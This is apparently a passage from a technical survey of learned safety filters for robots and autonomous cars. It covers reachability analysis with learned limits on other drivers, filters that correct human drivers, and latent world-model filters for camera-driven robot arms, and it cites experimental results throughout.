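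The trials show that the calculation is fast enough for walking robots, but they left out much of the perception problem. Motion-capture cameras supplied the positions, and each robot received the other's filtered action directly. A robot relying on its own cameras would have to estimate that action from noisy measurements of its teammate's movement.

### When the observer misjudges the intended action

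The observer also has to know the nominal action, which is what its teammate would have done without the obstacle. The robots in Nguyen and colleagues' system can compute this because they share a goal and plan for the whole team. A person or a robot from another manufacturer would not provide this information.

If the teammate on the line chooses to slow down and moves to 0.764 when the observer expected it to reach 1, the formula places an obstacle at 3 where there is none. Nguyen and colleagues ignore very small corrections and those that the spacing between the robots can explain, but they would not ignore this one if it exceeded the noise threshold.

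In two dimensions, the observer can also get the direction wrong. Suppose the obstacle is at (3, 0) and the filter changes a step from (1, 0) to (0.764, 0), but the observer believes the intended step was (1, 0.2). The formula then places the obstacle at (2.27, 1.27), an error of about 1.5 units, which is more than the obstacle's radius. If the intended step was (2, 0) and the observer believes it was (2, 0.2), the error is only 0.36. The same mistake matters less when the correction is large because it changes the correction's direction less. Assuming the wrong decay rate also misplaces the obstacle. In the one-dimensional example, an observer who assumes a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.5 places the obstacle at 4.9 instead of 3, and could then drive into the real one.

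Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) point out in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* that uncertainty about the demonstrator's goal can only reduce what an observer learns about the constraint. In one of their examples, the demonstrator might have wanted either a short path or a long one, so a long detour could be explained without an obstacle, and their method could not prove any state safe or unsafe. In another version, the cost had 20 unknown parameters, but all of its terms penalised long paths, and the method recovered the whole constraint. An observer may therefore need only a rough idea of a teammate's goal, if that idea rules out other explanations for the teammate's detour.

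Zhang and colleagues measured how a learned reward affects their method for inferring constraints from safe recordings. On one task with a four-legged robot, replacing the known reward with a neural network's estimate raised violations from 15 to 89 per 1,000 time steps. The method's optimality conditions use the reward's gradient, which can be wrong even when the network predicts the reward accurately. Training the network to match the gradient as well reduced violations to 67, but this required the true gradient, which an observer would not normally have.

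*Parameter Identification for Multirobot Systems Using Optimization-based Controllers* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2020) studies the reverse problem of inferring each robot's goal from the same motion when the observer already knows the collision constraints. It shows that the goal becomes harder to infer as more constraints are active, because the robot's motion is then devoted to avoiding collisions. In a plane, two active constraints with independent directions fix the velocity completely, so it carries no information about the goal. The best time to learn a teammate's goal is therefore before its filter intervenes, while it is still taking its nominal actions.

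### What each system must know in advance

| | Supervisor's safe set | Inverse safety filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle's position | known | inferred |
| Robot's dynamics | known, but the supervisor's beliefs about them are inferred | known |
| Intended action | not needed | needed whenever the filter intervenes |
| Evidence | 40 interventions per person on average | one corrected action |
| Noise in the evidence | part of the model | handled by ignoring small corrections |

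McPherson and colleagues fix the failure set and infer the dynamics that someone has in mind, while Nguyen and colleagues fix the dynamics and infer the failure set. Each group assumes one of the two, which avoids the ambiguity that Qadri and colleagues found in demonstrations. If an observer knew neither, a car that began to brake from 4 m/s could have brakes that slow it at 1 m/s² and a wall 8 m ahead, or brakes that slow it at 4 m/s² and a wall 2 m ahead. The observer could distinguish these explanations by seeing where the same car begins to brake at other speeds.

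## Learned limits on other drivers in a reachability calculation

Unlike Nguyen and colleagues' robots, a car in traffic cannot compute what the drivers around it intend to do. Reachability analysis therefore treats another driver as the disturbance in the Hamilton-Jacobi game, who may use any steering, braking or acceleration within the vehicle's physical limits to cause a crash.

Suppose a 5 m long car is driving exactly alongside another of the same length, 1.5 m away, with a concrete barrier on its other side. If the neighbour swerves toward it at 4 m/s², the gap closes in 0.87 seconds. Even if the car brakes at 8 m/s², it drops back only 3 m in that time, so the two still collide. The position is therefore inside the BRT, and a worst-case filter would never let the car enter it, although people overtake beside barriers every day. If the neighbour kept a steady forward speed and always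 swerved more gently than 2.4 m/s², the car could drop back the full 5 m in time, and the same position would be safe.

The result depends on which controls the calculation allows the other driver. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, show that several existing definitions of safe driving are versions of one game with different assumptions:

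| Definition | Assumed behaviour |
|---|---|
| Worst case | The other driver uses any physically possible control to cause a collision |
| Safety Force Field | Both cars carry out stopping procedures, in the worst combination |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Both cars slow down at fixed rates |
| Constant motion | Both cars keep their velocity and steering |

They also tried limits that vary with speed, such as cutting the steering range to a fifth at top speed, which noticeably changed the unsafe sets. They chose these limits by hand and suggested learning them from driving data.

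### Predicting people with a learned reward

An earlier remedy is to predict the other person's actions and guard only against the likely ones. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a noisily rational model of the same exponential form as maximum-entropy IRL:

P(u | x) = exp(βQ(x,u)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(βQ(x,u′)) over all actions u′.

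Q(x,u) is the total reward the person can still collect after taking action u in state x. The reward can come from IRL on earlier recordings or from a designer. The factor β scales the reward, and a higher β makes mistakes less likely under the model. Researchers traditionally call β the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as confidence in the model, because a sensible person will look irrational if the robot's model of their goal is wrong.

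The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of β after each of the person's actions. Suppose a person 10 m from their presumed goal can step 1 m forward, back, left or right, and wants to walk as little as possible. The probability of a step to the left is about one in 36,000 if β is 10, and 25% if β is 0.05. One such step shifts the odds toward 0.05 by a factor of about 9,000, and it takes seven steps straight toward the goal to shift them back. Fisac and colleagues let the estimate drift slowly toward even odds, so that older actions affect it less.

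They replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same room. In one setup, the walkers went around a coffee spill that was missing from the quadcopter's model. The quadcopter that inferred β generally stayed further from them than quadcopters with β fixed at 10 or 0.05, and reached its goal sooner. When the model was correct, all three performed about equally well.

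Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, apply this idea to the reachability game between two cars. They used IRL on recorded driving to weight five parts of a driver's reward: speed, comfort, staying on a reference path, progress and avoiding collisions. This learned reward decides which controls the game must guard against:

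1. The program generates possible manoeuvres for the other driver over the next two seconds. It calculates how likely each is for a driver who gives way to the robot car, and for one who expects the robot car to give way.
2. It updates its estimates of the driver's role and of β from the driver's recent behaviour.
3. It discards the manoeuvres whose probability is below a threshold.
4. It finds the highest and lowest controls in the remaining manoeuvres and looks up a BRT computed in advance for that range.

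If the driver's behaviour doesn't fit the model, β falls, more manoeuvres pass the threshold, and the BRT grows toward the worst case. The table shows how often the filter overrode the robot car's planner, averaged over 20 simulated interactions per test, none of which involved a collision.

| Other driver | Roundabout, worst case | Roundabout, restricted | Highway, worst case | Highway, restricted |
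|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores it | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The driver who does not behave as the model predicts holds constant controls, as a distracted person might. When Tian and colleagues removed the estimate of β and trusted the model fully, the robot car hit this driver in 25% of the runs.

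*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) shows how such a crash happens with a neural predictor. In a scene built from real traffic data, a driver waiting at a junction makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane, while the predictor forecasts little movement. The robot car approaches at 21 m/s. If it relies fully on the predictor, it detects the danger 10.5 m before the stop line, but needs 22 m to stop even when braking at 10 m/s². If it widens the range of predicted controls as confidence falls, it detects the danger at 52.5 m and stops with gentler braking of 4.2 m/s².

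This is more a demonstration than a test, because Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest confidence level by hand on this scene and one other. Their settings also stay well short of the worst case. Even at the lowest confidence, the range for each control extends only 0.54 standard deviations either side of the prediction, which covers about 41% of the predictor's original distribution. But the calculation allows the driver to hold an extreme control for three seconds, so it covers more positions than one would expect from this percentage.

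Other methods restrict the controls without using a reward. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) sorts driving data into six modes, such as turning left or accelerating, and computes a BRT for each. Its filter reverts to the physical limits when no mode fits. The simulations did not test wrong predictions, because the other car always followed its prediction exactly. *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior* (Shih, 2019) learns several nested ranges of controls from eight people, and the resulting sets contained 75% to 100% of their trajectories.

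Tian and colleagues replayed 200 interactions between real drivers and found that their BRT, computed from restricted controls, flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case BRT did. But even a BRT computed from the range of controls that the other car was about to use was more cautious than the real drivers.

### Learning how fast drivers let a gap close

In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) learn which controls drivers avoid when a collision is near, instead of predicting which ones they will choose. They assume that safe drivers never enter a state from which they might be unable to avoid a crash. The failure set is known to be the positions where two cars touch, but not how quickly drivers let the gap between them shrink.

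They describe this with a high-order control barrier function. As with the braking car, distance alone cannot serve as an ordinary CBF, because the condition would not contain the acceleration. A high-order CBF solves this by applying the barrier condition twice. Starting from a function b that is positive outside the failure set, it defines

ψ₁ = ḃ + α₁(b),  ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + α₂(ψ₁),

where a dot means the rate of change, and requires ψ₂ ≥ 0. The acceleration appears in ψ₂, so this condition limits what the driver may do. If the driver can always satisfy it, a car that starts with b and ψ₁ at zero or more will keep them there.

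The method learns the functions α₁ and α₂, which determine how late a driver may brake or turn. In the highway experiment, Leung and colleagues used straight lines through zero for both functions, so two slopes describe every driver's collision avoidance.

For a car at distance x from a wall and speed v, with both slopes equal to p, the condition becomes

u ≤ p²x − 2pv,

where u is the acceleration. Suppose a recorded driver holds a steady 4 m/s at 6 m from the wall. With p = 1, the highest permitted acceleration is −2 m/s², so the driver has broken the limit. With p = 2 it is +8 m/s², which fits the recording but permits far more than the driver did. The tightest fit is p = 1.33, where the limit is exactly zero. With this slope, a driver still travelling at 4 m/s at 4 m from the wall must brake at 3.6 m/s² or more. The method has extended the limit to a state that was not in the recording.

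Very steep slopes would fit any data because they permit everything. The training loss therefore combines large penalties for recorded controls that break the limit and for recorded states outside the invariant set with small penalties for leaving more room than is needed to fit the data. The small penalties level off, so cars far from any danger have little influence. A final term keeps the slopes small. Because the loss allows some violations, a few unusual recordings do not loosen the limit for everyone, but the learned limit may exclude some things real drivers do.

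Leung and colleagues used recordings of pairs of cars weaving through each other's lanes on a highway. They assumed a car cannot observe its neighbour's controls, so they trained a neural network to predict them. For each recorded moment, they used the least favourable control within three standard deviations of the prediction.

They contrast this with IRL, which tries to recover a driver's overall objective, including comfort and progress, and often models it without constraints. They want only the boundary of the controls that people, aggressive or passive, use to avoid collisions. They then solve the reachability game for the worst behaviour inside that boundary. In Tian and colleagues' method, a wrong reward can exclude an ordinary manoeuvre by assigning it a low value, whereas the learned boundary excludes a manoeuvre only if it closes the gap faster than the fitted slopes allow.

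### Which car has to give way

The learned condition involves both cars, because either can stop the gap from closing too fast. This creates a problem in the usual game, where the robot car chooses first and the other driver responds. The robot car could drive aggressively, and the calculation would assume that the other driver makes room to satisfy the condition.

For example, let each car choose an effort between −1 (pushing in) and 1 (giving way), and require the efforts to add up to at least zero. If the robot car chooses first, it can pick −1, which forces the other driver to pick 1. If the other driver chooses first, they can pick −1, and the robot car must give way fully. Leung and colleagues therefore reverse the order:

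min over u_B of max over u_A of ∇V · f(x, u_A, u_B), subject to the learned condition.

Here u_B is the other driver's control and u_A is the robot car's. The other driver chooses first and may pick any control that leaves the robot car at least one way to satisfy the condition. The robot car must then satisfy it. Leung and colleagues prove that this order never gives a higher safety value than the original one. Without a shared constraint, by contrast, the player who moves second normally has the advantage.

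### How much caution the learned limits remove

Leung and colleagues solved the game over a two-second horizon and compared the resulting definition of safety with three others. The table gives percentages of all states on their grid, for speeds between 15 and 30 m/s.

| Definition | Unsafe in total | Unsafe here, safe in the worst-case game | Safe here, unsafe in the worst-case game |
|---|---|---|---|
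| Worst case | 10.9% | – | – |
| Learned limits | 9.8% | 0.15% | 1.3% |
| Both cars brake | 11.9% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Constant motion | 12.2% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

The learned limits shrink the unsafe set by about a tenth. The braking and constant-motion definitions mark more states unsafe than the worst case does, because they don't let the robot car steer away. A small region is unsafe only under the learned limits, probably because the robot car must obey the condition too, which rules out some of its escape maneuvers.

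A reduction of a tenth is modest, but much of it may be where it is useful. In the example that Leung and colleagues plot, the worst-case set extends into the neighbouring lanes, so any car travelling alongside counts as unsafe. The learned set is much narrower.

Leung and colleagues then computed the safety values for recordings of real traffic on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles. The recordings contain no collisions, so ideally every state would have a positive value. The lowest value was −0.37 with the learned limits and −0.38 under the worst-case assumption, and the fifth percentiles were 0.23 and 0.24. The medians differed more, at 4.17 and 4.04. A switching filter intervenes only when the value is close to zero, where the two methods give nearly the same values, so there is little reason to expect fewer interventions with the learned limits on such a road. They did not test a filter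 that controls a car, which they list as future work.

### A driver who leaves the learned limits

Suppose drivers in the recordings never swerve toward a neighbour at more than 1 m/s². A filter with this limit lets the car drive beside the barrier in the earlier example. If the neighbour is texting and swerves at 4 m/s², the cars collide 0.87 seconds later whatever the filter does. The safety value was positive until the swerve began, but it was computed for a game that excluded this swerve. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that a driver who breaks the learned condition invalidates the assurance.

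They reply that better learning would make such mismatches rarer, and that a separate detector could watch for behaviour unlike the training data and act as an additional filter. The detector helps if the unusual behaviour develops slowly, like the U-turn, but not beside the barrier, where there is nothing to detect until the swerve begins. Tian and colleagues' method has the same weakness. When confidence falls, their filter returns to the worst-case BRT, but the car may already be inside it, and from there no action guarantees an escape. They reported no collisions with the distracted driver, but that driver's controls were constant, which makes a collision much easier to avoid than when a driver behaves normally and then swerves.

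A stronger defence is that no car can use ordinary roads while guarding against every swerve, so any practical filter has to rely on other drivers to some degree. Leung and colleagues place the whole burden on the robot car, which leaves open how much each driver should contribute. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses real driving data to learn how people share this burden in different scenes, and proposes using the result both for control and for analysing unsafe driving afterwards. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) defines responsibility as an agent's willingness to deviate from its desired control to accommodate others, and also estimates it from data.

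Suitable data are scarce for some road users, including cyclists. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that crash records involving cyclists are plentiful but do not show clearly what happened before the crash, and that there is little naturalistic driving data on cyclists. The paper makes the cyclist's part in the game depend on a hidden response to the car.

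### Filters that correct a human driver

The same calculations can protect a human driver, who then takes the place of the nominal controller. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter with 83 people in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa. The failure set covered leaving the track and touching another car. They learned the safety value by reinforcement learning over 12.8 million simulated steps, because they did not know the simulator's physics and each observation had 133 numbers.

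In training, they treated the simulator's own opponents as part of the environment and deliberately did not model them as adversaries. An adversarial opponent could always swerve into the driver's car, so the filter would have prohibited racing side by side and made overtaking impossible. Through this training, the value function contains learned limits on other drivers too, but nobody can read or check them as they could Leung and colleagues' two slopes.

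The filter uses Q(x,u), the smallest future margin if the driver's action u comes first and the best avoiding actions follow. It permits an action if

Q(x,u) ≥ γV(x),

with γ between 0 and 1, and otherwise finds the permitted action closest to the driver's own steering, throttle and brake. If V is 2 and γ is 0.9, for example, it rejects any action that would lower the margin below 1.8. This is a barrier condition that needs no model of the car. Oh and colleagues compared this smooth filter with a switching filter, which they call a last-resort filter, based on the same learned values.

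Each participant drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in an assigned condition, and another five minutes without help. The smooth filter assisted 29 drivers, the last-resort filter assisted another 29, and 25 drove unassisted throughout. To control for a placebo effect, all participants were told they might receive AI assistance in the middle session.

| | Smooth filter | Last-resort filter |
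|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with corrections | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average size of the change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The smooth filter intervened more often but more gently than the last-resort filter, and its drivers reported significantly more control, a smoother drive and higher satisfaction. This suggests that how often a filter intervenes is a poor measure of how restrictive it feels. Drivers with the smooth filter also had close to zero failures, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers, mainly because they left the track less often. The two filters did not differ significantly in collisions or failures.

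Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter does not reduce drivers' sense of control compared with having no filter. The evidence for this is weaker. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, and with groups of 25 to 29 people, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the experiences were equal. The simulator also did not move, so participants could not feel a jerk. Lap times did not improve significantly, and Oh and colleagues warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter and not develop their own skills.

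Two later systems give the human driver a different share of control. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) chooses between the driver's plan and an autonomous one, and reduced collisions on the driving benchmark Bench2Drive when it acted as a supervisor. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports a test in which a driver tried to race a real car around an oval track. The learned filter mostly followed the driver on the straights, but near the edge of the track it changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) at the road wheels. The car stayed on the track throughout, including in a turn the driver misjudged.

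## Safety filters for camera-driven robots with learned failure sets

The driving filters start from a failure set that an engineer can write down, such as the positions where two cars touch. No such formula exists for a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, because whether the bag spills depends on its folds and on the position of every sweet inside, which the cameras can't see. But anyone can recognise spilled sweets on a table. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore have a person label the images that show a failure, and use reachability analysis to work out how early the robot must act to prevent one.

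### Reachability inside a world model

The method has four steps:

1. Train a world model on recordings of camera images and robot actions. Its encoder compresses each image into a latent z, and its transition model predicts the next latent z′ from z and an action a.
2. Label the recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier ℓ(z) to be positive on safe latents and negative on failed ones.
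3. Compute a safety value V(z) and a backup policy by trying out actions in the world model instead of on the robot.
4. While the robot works, use V to check each action that the nominal controller proposes.

Labelling is quick. For the bag of sweets, the lead author took about two and a half hours to go through 1,300 recordings and pick the frame in which a spill began. Every later frame counted as failed. The classifier's training loss has the same form as the safe and unsafe penalties that Yang and Sibai use for their barrier, but here ℓ defines only the failure set, so a bag that is tipping but has not yet spilled still counts as safe.

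Reachability analysis adds the tipping bag. The safety value satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] },

which is the braking car's recursion with the classifier's output in place of the distance to the wall. E is an average over possible next latents, for world models that make random predictions. Averaging is more lenient than the worst-case game. If an action leads to a value of 1 nine times out of ten and to −0.5 otherwise, the average is 0.85 and the filter allows it. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could use the worst of several sampled predictions instead.

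Even in their simplest experiment, a latent consists of 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so they approximate V by reinforcement learning, with the discounted recursion of Fisac and colleagues. Each practice run in that experiment starts from a recorded image and lasts only 25 steps, because longer predictions drift away from anything in the recordings. The finished filter is a switching filter. To allow for errors in V, it intervenes when V(z′) is at or below a threshold above zero, either 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the experiment.

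### From a simulated car to a bag of Skittles

Researchers compared the filter with the exact backward reachable tube using a simulated Dubins car and a round obstacle. The filter received only the car's heading and an image of the scene, but it classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a network that knew the car's true position. From 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the filter's backup policy avoided a collision in 240, and the other network's policy avoided one in 246.

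The researchers then removed all right turns from the recordings. The new filter marked a state as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The world model had learned the dynamics of a car that cannot turn right, so reachability analysis returned that car's BRT.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded sequence, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen over. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip and the arm could no longer stop them from falling.

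| Filter | Success | Block toppled | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

SQRL, an earlier method, estimates the risk of a future violation and overrides actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. Halving the threshold prevented only a few more failures and left most tasks unfinished. Each row covers 50 runs, so the gap between 28% and 20% is four runs and could be due to chance. The reachability filter's clearer advantage is that it reduced failures without stopping the arm, although a block still fell in one run out of five.

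In the hardware test, a Franka arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The recordings consisted of 1,000 sequences of random actions, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. The same filter supervised a human operator and two policies trained by imitation. One policy learned from careful lifts, and the other learned to lift the bag by its closed end from demonstrations in which the researchers had secretly sealed the opening.

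With an unsealed bag, the badly taught policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled most of the sweets. The careful policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

The filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the tablecloth was black. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Spilled sweets count as a failure with either brand, but the stiffer bag moves differently when the robot lifts it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags but the transition model predicted the motion of a Skittles bag.

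### Labelled failures compared with inferred constraints

In this method, people label the failure set and reachability analysis computes the BRT from it. Inverse constraint learning (ICL) instead infers a constraint from safe behaviour, and under the conditions that Qadri and colleagues describe, this constraint is already an approximate BRT.

| | Labelled failures and reachability | ICL |
|---|---|---|
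| Recordings | any quality, including some failures | safe behaviour by a near-optimal expert |
| Labels | safe or failed, for each image | none |
| Expert's reward | not needed | usually known |
| Dynamics | learned from the recordings | usually a simulator |
| Learned directly | failure set | approximate BRT of the expert's robot |

ICL suits dangers that nobody wants to record, such as rollovers. The labelling method needs some recorded failures, because a world model trained without any spills cannot predict one. However, the labelling method does not depend on how well anyone performs the task, and even clumsy or random movements are useful because they show what the actions do.

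The failure set is worth reusing on another robot, but the BRT transfers poorly because it depends on the robot's control authority. A weaker arm could keep the definition of a spill, but it would need its own world model and a new value function. Even the classifier transfers only if the second robot's images produce similar latents. A frozen, pretrained image encoder, like the one in the Skittles experiment, makes similar latents more likely than an encoder trained for one robot does. The researchers did not test such a transfer.

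The labels must also mark failures, not their causes. If an annotator marks the moment when a bag begins to tip too fast, the failure set will include part of the first robot's BRT. This does little harm on that robot, but a stronger robot might still be able to save the bag.

### Situations missing from the recordings

A filter based on a world model can overlook a danger because the model's predictions are wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose recordings never show it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions learns to rate the drive as harmless.

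Their method, UNISafe, treats unreliable predictions as failures. Several networks each predict a probability distribution for the next latent. The uncertainty u is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If five networks agree that a block is equally likely to fall left or right, u is zero, because the outcome is random but the networks know the odds. If they make five equally precise predictions that do not overlap, u is log 5, or about 1.6. The margin function then becomes

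min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive scaling factor and ε is now the highest acceptable uncertainty, which the researchers set by conformal calibration. Reachability analysis extends this margin forward in time, so the robot also avoids states that would lead it unavoidably into unfamiliar territory.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that pulled the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions:

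| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with a filter that used only labelled failures, but it intervened about five times as often. The version in the last row does not distinguish uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to randomness. It had slightly fewer failures than standard UNISafe but left far more tasks unfinished, so making this distinction made the filter less conservative but did not reduce failures.

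In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter without u. The calibration limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar movement for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one.

*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) presents a method that keeps a robot out of unfamiliar situations without failure labels or a world model. Its safe region contains the poses from which the robot's camera can see the goal and its vision network can recognise it. A barrier filter steers the arm back before it leaves this region. In 50 real-world runs of one imitation policy, success rose from 60% to 87%. The region describes where the policy works well, not which states are failures, so the filter would not stop a policy from spilling the bag while the camera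 has a perfect view of it.

### Constraints chosen at run time

The filters trained on labelled failures have a fixed failure set, so a new rule requires a new classifier and value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply an image of what must not happen, such as chocolates lying in one part of a table. The filter encodes this image as a latent z_c and treats any state too similar to it as a failure. During training, encodings of random images from the recordings serve as z_c, and a single value function V(z; z_c) learns to handle them all.

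The similarity measure affects a filter's errors more than the number of constraints does. In a simulated car test, AnySafe classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1% for a filter with one fixed obstacle and an ordinary classifier. A fixed filter with AnySafe's similarity measure missed 8.0%, so handling many constraints added almost nothing to the error. Comparing the world model's raw latents directly raised the share of missed unsafe states to 48%.

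The researchers trained the similarity measure on labelled positions of the car in simulation and of the small objects on the real table. AnySafe can therefore forbid different arrangements of objects, but a rule about spills would need other labels. In 30 replayed sweeps by a real arm, the objects were inside the forbidden region in less than 2% of the recorded states. The researchers also trained separate filters for two regions. AnySafe adapted to an image showing a place between those regions, where neither separate filter detected the danger. The method assumes that the user's image resembles those in the world model's training data.

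A user may find it easier to say "avoid the wine bottle" than to provide a picture. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one value function that takes camera images and a written constraint as input, both encoded by the pretrained robot model π0.5. They compared it with separate filters for each constraint in simulation, over 50 scenes per task. Each cell below gives the collision rate and then task success.

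| Task | No filter | Separate filters | One language filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 76% / 100% | 56% / 54% | 46% / 40% |
| Wipe a table | 84% / 62% | 58% / 6% | 72% / 6% |

The language filter reduced collisions but greatly impaired the task, and the arm wiped away hardly any dirt with either type of filter. Results were better when the instruction named which coloured block to pick up next. With three blocks, the arm followed the order in 80% of runs with the language filter, compared with 74% with separate filters.

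To test whether the filter followed instructions, the researchers had the controller approach two objects, only one of which the filter was instructed to avoid. In the object-moving task, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the rates were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones.

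During training, the simulator supplied the distances that defined failure. On a real robot, a vision-language model might judge the images instead. Of the eleven models that Tabbara and colleagues tested, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall, but recognised only 56% of the failures. A filter trained on its labels would learn to treat many failed states as safe.

### One filter for several robot bodies

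Two robots with the same constraint can have different BRTs. For example, two arms can move their hands along the same path while their elbows swing through different parts of the room. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) therefore gives the value function a set of numbers describing each link of each arm, including the link's position and velocity. The value function combines these numbers with a three-dimensional encoding of the scene, so the same network can assign different safety values to different arms.

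The researchers trained the filter on four of five two-armed robots and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each robot had been left out once. In five simulated tasks, the planner did not account for an obstacle in the robot's path.

| | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| Robot left out of training | 49.8% | 29.4% |

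The filter's effect varied between robots. Collisions fell from 66.0% to 60.4% on the Franka, even though it has seven joints per arm and the robots used to train the filter had six. On the Piper, they rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. Filters trained on just one robot reduced collisions on unfamiliar robots to 54.4%, achieving about two thirds of the improvement from training on four. The pretrained encoder's training data may have included the left-out robot, so only the filter is known not to have been trained on it.

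### Why abrupt switching stalls the task

All the latent reachability filters above can abruptly replace a proposed action, which may prevent a failure without helping the robot finish its task. Suppose a policy proposes lifting a bag by its closed end. The filter substitutes an action chosen for safety, the policy proposes the same lift again, and the arm stays where it is. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) measured this with the Skittles bag. Their unfiltered policy succeeded in 38% of runs and spilled in the other 62%. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled in 62% of runs and success remained at 38%.

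A barrier filter could guide the arm to a better grasp by choosing the acceptable action closest to the policy's own. The test for an acceptable action limits how far that action may lower the safety value. It is the same barrier condition that Oh and colleagues used for racing, except for a small safety offset. The exact V works as a barrier in theory, but the latent value functions described so far work poorly as barriers, for two reasons.

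The first is the classifier. Suppose it outputs 1 when the braking car is in front of the wall and −1 when the car is at or beyond it, and the car is moving at 4 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s².

| Distance to wall | V from the distance | V from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 | 1 |
| 4 m | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 m | −0.5 | −1 |

With the classifier, V stays at 1 as the car approaches, as long as the car still has room to stop. Any action that preserves this room satisfies the barrier condition, so the filter intervenes abruptly at the last moment.

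Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove that the steepest slope of V, written L_V, is limited by the steepest slope of the margin function, L_ℓ:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }.

Here γ is the discount factor, and L_f is the largest factor by which one time step can stretch the distance between two states. The bound requires γL_f to be below 1, and in that case a smooth margin is enough to make the value function smooth. The bound does not prove their stronger statement that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin, which they support with experiments.

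Their remedy uses the same safe and failed labels. It penalises the classifier when its slope along straight lines between safe and failed latents differs from a chosen value, so the classifier's output falls gradually as a latent approaches failure.

The other defect is in the training data. The value network is trained mainly on actions from the backup policy, which may never grasp the bag. A barrier filter must compare actions close to those of the task policy, where the network's estimates are unreliable. The researchers therefore use the task policy to generate half of the training episodes. The resulting filter, LatentCBF, samples thousands of possible actions and returns the acceptable one closest to the task policy's choice. Evaluating 7,600 samples takes about 10 milliseconds.

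On the Skittles task, LatentCBF raised success from 38% to 80% without a single spill in 60 runs. The runs were divided equally between three starting positions:

| Filter | Policy always unsafe | Policy always safe | Policy varies | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
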